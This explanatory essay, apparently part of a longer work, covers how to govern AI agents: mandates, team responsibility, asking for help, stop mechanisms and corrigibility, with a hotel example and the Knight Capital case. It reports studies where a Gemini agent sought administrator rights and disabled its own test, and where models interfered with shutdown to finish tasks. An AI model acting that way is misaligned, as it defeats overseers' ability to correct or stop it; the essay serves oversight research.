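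The Spec includes small mandates. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an agent that must propose terms, including a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour time limit, before it books a business trip to London. It may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would serve the user. In another example, a user wants a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and it must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

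According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Spec also allows a model to point out that the user could regret an angry email, but the model may not treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as the user's decision. The model must support correction and shutdown, flag its disagreements, and not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

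OpenAI writes these terms and trains its models to respect them. Developers set further terms within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the work within both. A hotel that builds its agent on a GPT model can therefore set the agent's mandate only within OpenAI's terms, which the hotel can't change. This protects outsiders, since OpenAI's customers can't negotiate away its firmest rules. But OpenAI also has its own interests. The goals in an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm.

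OpenAI can also change the terms, though it invites public comment. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the previous version was only ten weeks old when OpenAI replaced it. In the new version, the duty to control and report side effects is no longer among the highest-level rules but is a principle that users can explicitly override, although many side effects affect other people.

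Mowshowitz finds the new version of OpenAI's Spec much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Better examples would help but couldn't make the Spec complete. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Responsibility within a team of agents

A mandate for several agents has to specify who is responsible for the overall result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The software had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average.

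The two targets were incompatible. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 27 means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each, which averages $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both targets and had to decide how far to miss each.

Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so the gap didn't simply grow with capability.

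Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. These are the estimated gains on the sepsis task over the ordinary team, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points |
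| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 points |

The safety lead was one of the coders, was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. On the sepsis task, only the lead and specification together worked reliably. The lead alone gave uneven results on two models, and the specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. Group chat partly improved results on two models. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety.

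To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The specification hardly changed these behaviours, and seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the program. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

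The study covers only Claude models, and it uses the single agent's compromise as the standard, which may not be the right balance between lives and money. Its finding that shared responsibility failed is still useful to anyone drafting a mandate. The hotel's agents for food, linen and cleaning supplies could together overfill the storeroom even if each kept to its budget. One of them should be responsible for the total and have the authority to cancel the others' orders.

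### Whether an agent agrees, and what enforces the terms

Levine and colleagues describe a contract as an agreement that parties join freely because each expects to be better off than with its best alternative. The hotel's agent has no alternative, such as another job, and its makers trained it to accept instructions, so its acceptance is not consent in that sense.

An agent can agree in a weaker, practical sense if it restates the terms correctly, keeps to them, and objects to terms it can't meet. The manager can test whether it objects by deliberately including contradictory terms, such as a minimum stock of linen that costs more than the linen budget. If the agent accepts these as readily as workable terms, its acceptance doesn't show whether terms are workable. This agreement is about conduct, unlike the agreement in Aumann's theorem, which is about estimates, so the manager and the agent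 can disagree about next week's fish prices and both keep to the spending limit.

A person who breaks a contract may have to pay damages or lose future work. An agent has no money, and losing the job may mean nothing to it, so the hotel needs other means of enforcement:

| Term | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Spending limits, approved suppliers, cap on stock | The ordering system rejects the order |
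| Referring contracts without a right to cancel | The system holds the contract until the manager signs |
| Expiry after 90 days | The agent's access to the ordering system ends |
| Stating assumptions, not trading in forecasts | The agent's training, backed by spot checks |

Klein and colleagues stress that enforcing limits outside the agent prevents a faulty or malicious agent from exempting itself. This works for terms a computer can check. Terms that call for judgement depend mainly on training, which is imperfect, so the manager should test those most often.

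None of these mechanisms makes the manager answer the telephone. If the manager misses half of the agent's calls, the agent skips half of the orders it refers, whatever the parties intended. The owners would see from a log of unanswered calls that the manager's side of the agreement needs attention too.

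## Agents that ask when they are unsure

A manager who misses half of an agent's requests for help may miss the important ones, so the agent should ask rarely and about the right things. Its mandate lists matters to refer to the manager, but it will also meet situations that nobody foresaw, and then it has to judge whether it knows enough to act. If it asked only about unfamiliar situations, it could handle thousands of routine actions alone and leave the manager time for the new situations.

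*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out the conditions under which an agent that asks when unsure can be safe. In the paper's model, the agent sees a situation at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

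The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

P = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

If each step carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The hotel's agent takes 16,800 steps in a night, and the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 20 million. For a 99% chance of surviving the night, the risk per step would have to be below about 1 in 1.7 million.

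The average payoff is 99.9% in both of the first two cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Most learning theory still uses sums or averages. By that standard, a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is doing well, although one of those mistakes could be fatal.

Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as runs get longer.

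### Why some problems require constant questions

No method can achieve both aims in every case. Suppose each situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a small risk, with no pattern to which action is safe. That risk is zero at the edges of a section, rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000.

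An agent meets a million random situations on this line and asks 1,000 questions. That leaves at least 9,000 sections where it has no answer and has to guess. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Ten thousand well-placed questions would solve this problem, but an agent that asked that many would still fail if the line were divided more finely.

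Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks a question shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. This holds even if the agent knows in advance which situations it will meet. The proof uses a problem built to be as hard as possible, so it doesn't show that buying food is that hard. It does show that an agent can't safely ask less often over time unless answers in one situation carry over to others.

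### When an agent can safely ask less

The positive result needs four assumptions:

- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent copies in situation x what the mentor did in situation x′, it loses at most L × distance(x, x′) in safety, for some fixed number L.
- The mentor follows a fixed rule, and the agent knows a set of possible rules that includes it.
- That set is simple enough to learn from examples.
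- The agent can measure how far a situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

The third assumption has two versions. The first requires a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest group of situations for which every combination of answers matches some rule in the set. Rules of the form "approve orders below some amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule approves a $900 order and refuses a $500 one. This version also requires that situations don't cluster too tightly, which stops an opponent from repeatedly picking orders right at the unknown limit. The second version allows such an opponent but requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This is a stricter requirement, and these spending limits don't meet it if the limit can be any amount in a range.

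At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one of the possible rules at random, favouring those that have matched the mentor's answers, and sees what action that rule recommends.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose this same action.
3. If that situation is further away than a set distance ε, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
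4. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The agent also sometimes asks at random, to learn which rules are wrong. In the hotel, an order of fish for 300 guests would pass the test if the manager had approved one for 280. A deposit to a foreign bank account would resemble nothing the manager had approved, so the agent would ask. A similar deposit that the manager had refused wouldn't count as a precedent for paying.

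The method works because learning limits the number of mistakes, M, and the familiarity test limits the extra risk from each one to L × ε. The total extra risk is therefore at most M × L × ε. If L is 0.01, ε is 0.1 and the agent makes 50 mistakes, the total is at most 5%. The agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, which reduces the total risk, but ε shrinks slowly enough that questions still become rarer.

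The agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, but no safer. If the mentor's own choices carry a 0.1% risk at each step, a perfect copy has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI at all.

### When one choice determines what comes next

An agent's choices usually affect what it faces later, and it has to do useful work as well as avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to this setting. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. An agent can't find out which is which without risking Hell.

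Some earlier definitions of success judge an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a state where all actions are equally bad would then count as perfect. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but chooses their own actions.

The agent's total shortfall in reward over T steps is provably at most (T + 1) × R, where R is a limit on its total extra risk in the catastrophe model. Since R approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per step. The limit has to hold for every possible catastrophe at once, including ones the agent doesn't know about. It can hold only if the agent ends up in much the same situations as the mentor.

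The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may fall very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on that share after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, the limit after a million steps is about 3% when n is 1, but 53% when n is 10. With n at 10, reaching 10% would take 10^22 steps. These limits are for the hardest cases, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect existing examples of the mentor's decisions to help a great deal. A hotel, for example, could supply years of past orders.

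### A mentor who is fallible and slow

These theorems assume a mentor who follows the same rule however many questions the agent asks, but people are less consistent. The testers approved more planted dangers later in a session. An agent that learns from a tired manager's answers may treat a careless approval as a precedent for every similar order.

The theorems also assume that nothing changes until the mentor answers. An employee who thinks 100 times as fast as their boss may understand that some decisions belong to the boss, but a 12-minute wait for an answer would feel like 20 hours. If the employee can do nothing else in the meantime, it makes sense to guess more often.

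Suppose an employee produces $1 of value a minute and guesses the boss's view wrongly 10% of the time. Waiting 12 minutes for the boss's answer costs $12, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess would cost more than $120. If the employee works 100 times as fast, the same wait costs $1,200, and asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would cost more than $12,000. The boss now settles far fewer decisions, even though the boss's judgement is as good as before. How much harm this does depends on how much the guesses matter before the boss corrects them.

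Competition can make waiting even more harmful. A supplier's fast agent might offer the hotel a complicated contract on terms that get worse every minute. The manager then has to judge the contract under pressure or lose the deal by taking time to think. The hotel can avoid some of this by collecting the manager's views on such contracts in advance, but only for questions that someone has anticipated. Like an employee who doesn't understand a subject, the hotel's agent may also fail to see that it should ask the manager.

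Late answers lose value quickly in practice. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the consulting firm PwC removed a piece of information from each agent's instructions and supplied it partway through the run. These are the shares of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, on a test of short tasks with software tools:

| When the missing information arrived | Goal missing | Input missing |
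|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A goal is missing when the agent is not told clearly what to produce, and an input is missing when it is not told where to get the data. An agent can often find the right data by searching, but if it misunderstands the goal, most of its work goes toward the wrong result. The groups were small, with as few as five combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The pattern also varies with the kind of information. In software repair, supplying a missing rule 90% of the way through the run still raised success from 56% to 68%.

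A faster agent leaves less time for someone to answer its questions. If a run takes an hour and the manager takes 12 minutes to reply, the answer to a question asked at the start arrives 20% of the way through. If the agent is ten times faster and doesn't wait, it finishes in six minutes, before the answer arrives.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search their records for a missing fact, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Let p be the chance that the fact is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

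q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, q(k), the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, starts at 30% and falls to about 4% after four failures. An agent with no other work should keep searching while it waits for the person, as long as q(k) multiplied by the expected combined cost of the person's time and the remaining delay is greater than the cost of a search.

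An agent can sometimes do better by asking sooner if it has other work to do. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and it needs the person's answer half the time. If the same agent has one unit of independent work, it should ask at once and work while the person answers. This raises the chance that it takes up the person's time from 50% to 75%. A company that judges its agents by how few questions they ask could therefore discourage good questions.

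When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose missing fact is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing fact probably isn't. The person should answer A first, but if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should start with B instead. A's agent will probably find its fact in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. In simulations, a policy that estimates how the tasks in each pair delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person is always right and that every agent knows which fact it lacks.

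### How often agents and people stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often such questions come up in real use. The study, published in February, examined how people supervise Claude Code, and found that they approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
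| Turns in which the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures measure how often people interrupt, not whether they do so in time. They also date from before automatic review became the default.

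On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary of the findings. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked first.

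An agent that asks only before irreversible actions could still ask questions faster than a manager can answer them. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would ask a question about every six minutes, which is too often for a manager who needs 12 minutes to answer each one.

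### Whether agents notice what they don't know

The familiarity test works only if the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. They also assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation. The food orders for the cancelled conference looked just like earlier ones the manager had approved, so the agent would have found nothing unfamiliar even with a perfect comparison of everything it could see.

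*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such gaps. Researchers at Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training and testing AI, took 300 programming and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person that answered only questions about the gaps.

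The four models passed 67% to 91% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had complete information, but only 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps, though nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. The chance of missing at least one gap grows with the number of gaps, much as risks compound in Plaut's model. An agent that independently notices each of four gaps 61% of the time notices all four in only 14% of attempts.

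The tasks are less forgiving than ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing and couldn't succeed without filling. Better models have also since replaced the ones they tested. But asking can improve with training. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for asking about real gaps and penalised irrelevant questions, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

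An agent that asks all its questions at the outset can miss most of the gaps in its task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could read only the task description. Together with the findings on late answers, this suggests that an agent should confirm the goal before it starts, then explore a little and ask about the details before building much on them. Left to themselves, the models that Gulati and colleagues tested did neither. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with the first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

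An agent may not ask for help even when it has good evidence that it needs it. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to repair software, then interfered with the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could restore progress, the agent found enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs. Yet about a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step five, but then tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the test it was supposed to pass.

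Chen and colleagues used software to determine when a model's log contained enough evidence that it was stuck, by matching the log against a list for each obstacle. The model could have failed to draw that conclusion, so these runs don't prove that it knew it was stuck. The result for a company is the same either way, and all the unsafe requests that the researchers detected came after the log contained enough evidence.

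Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that reached a limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also cut the share of runs with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool led to a few unnecessary requests for help. One small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly ever used it. For that model, a separate monitor watched for the telltale evidence and prompted a review of the remaining work. This raised the model's success on a separate set of tasks from 7.6% to 21.8% once the obstacle was gone.

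In almost all requests for help, the agent named the obstacle and what it needed, but in 35.7% it only partly described what it had already done and checked. A manager who gets such a request has to work out the rest before answering, which uses up some of the time that asking selectively was meant to save.

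## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

An agent that doesn't realise it has gone wrong won't ask for help, so someone else has to notice the fault and correct it. Correction time runs from the start of a fault to the moment a correction takes effect:

correction time = time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a minute. Its principal needs ten minutes to notice a fault and five to decide what to do, and the stop command takes another minute to reach every part of the system. The agent takes 16,000 actions in that time. Halving the detection time would prevent 5,000 of them, halving the decision time would prevent 2,500, and making the stop command instant would prevent only 1,000.

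Detection matters most here because it takes longest. In other cases, people quickly notice that something is wrong, and most of the delay comes from deciding what to do.

### What a correction can still achieve

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but leaves the earlier ones in place. Reversing an action restores the situation before it. Compensating makes up for some of the harm, and preventing blocks the action before it takes effect. The options depend on the action:

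| Response | The agent orders 4,000 unneeded sheets | The agent emails guests' passport details to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No further orders go out | No further emails go out |
| Reversing | The hotel cancels before noon | Impossible once somebody has read the email |
| Compensating | After noon, the hotel pays a fee to return the sheets | The hotel warns the guests and pays for new passports |
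| Preventing | The ordering system rejects the order | The email system blocks the message |

If nobody can undo an action, the only way to avoid its harm is to prevent it. Stopping the agent can still keep it from repeating the action, and compensation can help the people affected. A correction time of 16 minutes is short enough for the sheets if the hotel can cancel them until noon, but it is too long for the email.

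### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cases of people trying to correct fast machines come from financial markets. Trading programs are simpler than AI agents, but both act faster than the people responsible for them.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost nearly 1,000 points. This briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

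Investigators traced the fall to one large investor's automated selling of E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at a rate based on recent trading volume, regardless of price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. Buyers withdrew, and the disruption spread to individual shares, some of which traded at one cent.

The exchanges had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required a 10% fall and its first stage didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. By 2:45 the Dow was down about 9%, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms. At about that time, an automatic rule at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, though one case can't prove that the pause was the cause. Five seconds was too short for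 people to work out what had happened, but it gave new buy orders time to arrive.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, lost control of the system that sent its orders to the market. The SEC described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started the old program on that server. Power Peg should have stopped once it filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and never retested the program.

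When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

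Knight had early signs of the problem. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. The account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. Knight's main risk monitor didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

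Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that point would have halted the orders without waiting for people to detect the fault and decide what to do. Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

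Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote real prices. The SEC also criticized Knight for fixing that system without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders for different reasons.

### When to stop before finding the cause

Knight's staff searched for an explanation before they stopped the system. A simple comparison shows when it is better to stop first. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, H the harm it does each minute, w the minutes needed to investigate, and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping first is better if

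p × H × w > (1 − p) × S

Suppose the hotel manager sees a strange pattern of orders and thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. The fault would cost $100 a minute, investigating takes 15 minutes, and a needless stop costs $300. Letting the agent run during the investigation has an expected cost of $300 (20% of $1,500), compared with $240 for stopping it first (80% of $300), so the manager should stop the agent even though it is probably working properly.

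A faster agent usually does more harm per minute, which is a reason to stop it on weaker evidence. People under pressure may not weigh this well, so a company should decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to stop the agent, and write that threshold down.

### How trading halts and price limits work

American exchanges adopted such thresholds after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. Their market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, now depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

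| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Software checks the index every second. The first two trading halts can each happen only once a day. Unlike batch auctions, which execute orders together at set intervals, a halt does not change how trading works the rest of the time.

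A price limit applies to a single share. It forbids trades outside a band of prices but allows them inside it, according to a UK Government impact assessment. An equivalent rule for an AI agent would block unusually large orders while letting the rest of its work continue.

The exchanges set thresholds in advance partly because a market in panic may stop anyway. According to the MWCB Working Group, the presidential task force that studied the 1987 crash argued that planned halts were far better than waiting for systems to fail. A fixed threshold also saves the time needed to decide whether to stop, though the stop still has to take effect. When the stock exchanges halted trading in March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange CME had to stop futures trading by hand. Although they were already on an open call with the other exchanges, they needed about a minute, and traders exchanged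 about 4,400 contracts in the meantime. Those trades stood, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades recorded after the halts.

Thresholds can also go out of date. In 1988, the first halt required a fall of 250 points in the Dow, or 12%. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points, but by the time it stopped trading on 27 October 1997, that too was a fall of only about 4.5%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998). All the firms the SEC interviewed considered the threshold too low. The exchanges later switched to percentages.

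### Whether halts help, and whether traders rush to beat them

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group found that price swings subsided after trading resumed, and that every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

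*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results for the same month. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after trading resumed, but the halts supported purchases of the hardest-hit shares. The study concludes that halts help to stabilise the market.

The main objection is that a halt can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Traders who fear they won't be able to sell during a halt may sell beforehand, which pushes the market towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The events of October 1997 fit this description. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning and 0.03% a minute before the first halt. After trading resumed, they fell by 0.10% a minute until a second halt closed the market early. Almost all the firms interviewed said the prospect of a second halt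 had pushed prices down. The SEC considered this possible but said one event couldn't prove it.

The finance professor Hui Chen and three colleagues built a model in which investors sell because they don't want to be stuck with shares during a halt. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they also examined futures trading from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility rose as the market approached a threshold for a halt. This fits the model, but a market near a threshold has already fallen a long way, which could make it volatile for other reasons. In January 2016, China introduced a halt with a tight 5% threshold. Trading stopped on two of the first four days, and China soon abolished the rule.

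In March 2020, by contrast, the American market fell past 7% after each halt but never reached 13%. The MWCB Working Group takes this as evidence against a magnet effect at either level. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back before those halts instead of rushing to trade. Overall, the evidence supports halts for rare, extreme falls more than for moderate ones, when a halt interrupts trading that may be working normally.

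An AI agent could also rush to act before a limit takes effect. If the hotel's agent loses its unspent budget at 8 a.m. and its instructions reward full cupboards, it has a reason to buy unneeded food at 7:55. The hotel can avoid this by carrying the budget over or by not rewarding stock for its own sake.

### Limiting the harm from an AI agent

An exchange can halt all trading in its market at once because every order passes through it. But AI agents act through many companies' systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that intermittent oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to intervene. So the companies that build and use an agent have to provide most of the means of stopping it.

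One of them is a staged release of effects. The agent works at full speed, but its orders wait in a queue before they reach anyone outside the company. If it takes N actions a minute, the correction time is t and the queue holds each action for h minutes, the number that take effect before the correction is

N × (t − h), or zero if h is at least t

In the opening example, a ten-minute queue reduces the escaped actions from 16,000 to 6,000, and a 16-minute queue stops them all. But this works only if someone can detect the fault while the actions are still in the queue. If the first sign of the fault is a supplier's complaint, the queue only delays the harm and its discovery.

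A company can also release an agent's work to a few customers or hotels first, but this gives warning of problems only if they put the work to real use. Knight installed its new code in stages over several days and got no warning, because the trading service that needed the code didn't start until 1 August.

A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the fault. If each of the 16,000 actions wastes $5, the total is $80,000, but a $30,000 limit stops the spending after 6,000 actions. It would not stop an email that costs nothing to send but reveals guests' passport details.

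Permissions can expire every few minutes unless a person or a monitoring program renews them. With a five-minute permission, the agent in the example can take at most 5,000 actions after the last renewal, even if a stop command never reaches it. The system that carries out the actions must check the expiry time, so that the agent can't ignore it. Expiry protects against a lost connection or an absent manager, but not against a fault that nobody has noticed, because the manager will keep renewing the permission. Renewing by hand would take 168 confirmations in the hotel agent's 14-hour night, so a monitoring program would have to handle most of them.

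Rollback restores an earlier copy of the records or software that the agent changed. Suppose a fault runs for 16 minutes before a correction takes effect, and the last good copy is an hour old by then. Restoring that copy removes the fault but also discards the 44 minutes of good work done before the fault began. More frequent checkpoints reduce this loss. The copy must also be safe to use, and the old code that Knight reverted to was not. Rollback can't retrieve goods or messages that have left the company.

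In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) review the evidence on AI agents up to August 2026. They find that the tools agents act through have expanded more convincingly than the evidence that agents can recover from failure. Researchers often test recovery in settings they can reset, but an agent's dealings with real suppliers and guests can't be reset.

### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

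Stopping an agent halfway through a job can be worse than letting it finish or never starting it. Suppose the hotel's agent is changing linen suppliers. If the manager stops it after it has cancelled the old contract but before it signs the new one, the hotel will have no linen on Monday.

The early close in October 1997 caused a similar problem. One firm lost more than $1 million because it couldn't close out a position in time. Traders told the SEC that losses could have been severe across many firms if large numbers of options had expired that day.

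An agent therefore needs a safe state to return to, which its principal should define before the work starts. For the hotel, this could mean that confirmed orders remain in place, standing orders for bread and milk continue, the old linen contract stays in force until someone signs a new one, and the agent sends nothing else. The right state depends on the task, and a program that only drafts reports can stop at any point.

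The time the agent takes to reach a safe state adds to the correction time. The hotel could allow two minutes for an orderly stop and then cut off all access. At 20 actions a minute, the agent could take at most 40 more actions. If the manager suspects that the agent is working against the hotel, even 40 is too many, and ordinary software should do the cleanup instead.

### What corrigibility adds to a working switch

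An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction by its principal, including a change of goal or a shutdown. It must not resist correction, for example by disabling a stop command. It also must not make correction seem unnecessary by leaving bad news out of its report or talking the manager out of wanting to intervene, or rush an order through so that nothing is left to correct when the manager arrives. The agent may still object openly, as long as it then complies.

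A stop switch that works in a test can still fail if the agent interferes with it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Even without fear or a wish to survive, an agent can have a reason to interfere under almost any goal, because it can't finish its task once it has been stopped. In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, but a corrigible agent has to accept correction even when it is sure it is right.

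Corrigibility isn't enough by itself. Nothing in Knight's router prevented people from stopping it, but the company still lost $460 million because nobody did so in time. An agent that accepts every correction can also be controlled by anyone who sends one, so it has to check that a stop or a new goal comes from its principal.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could complete a simple task. Under particular instructions, some did so in up to 97% of trials, even though they had been told not to. The results varied greatly between models and with the wording and placement of the instruction. The setting was artificial and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the percentages don't predict how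 often a current agent would resist in ordinary work. The trials do show that a clear instruction to allow shutdown isn't a reliable safeguard.

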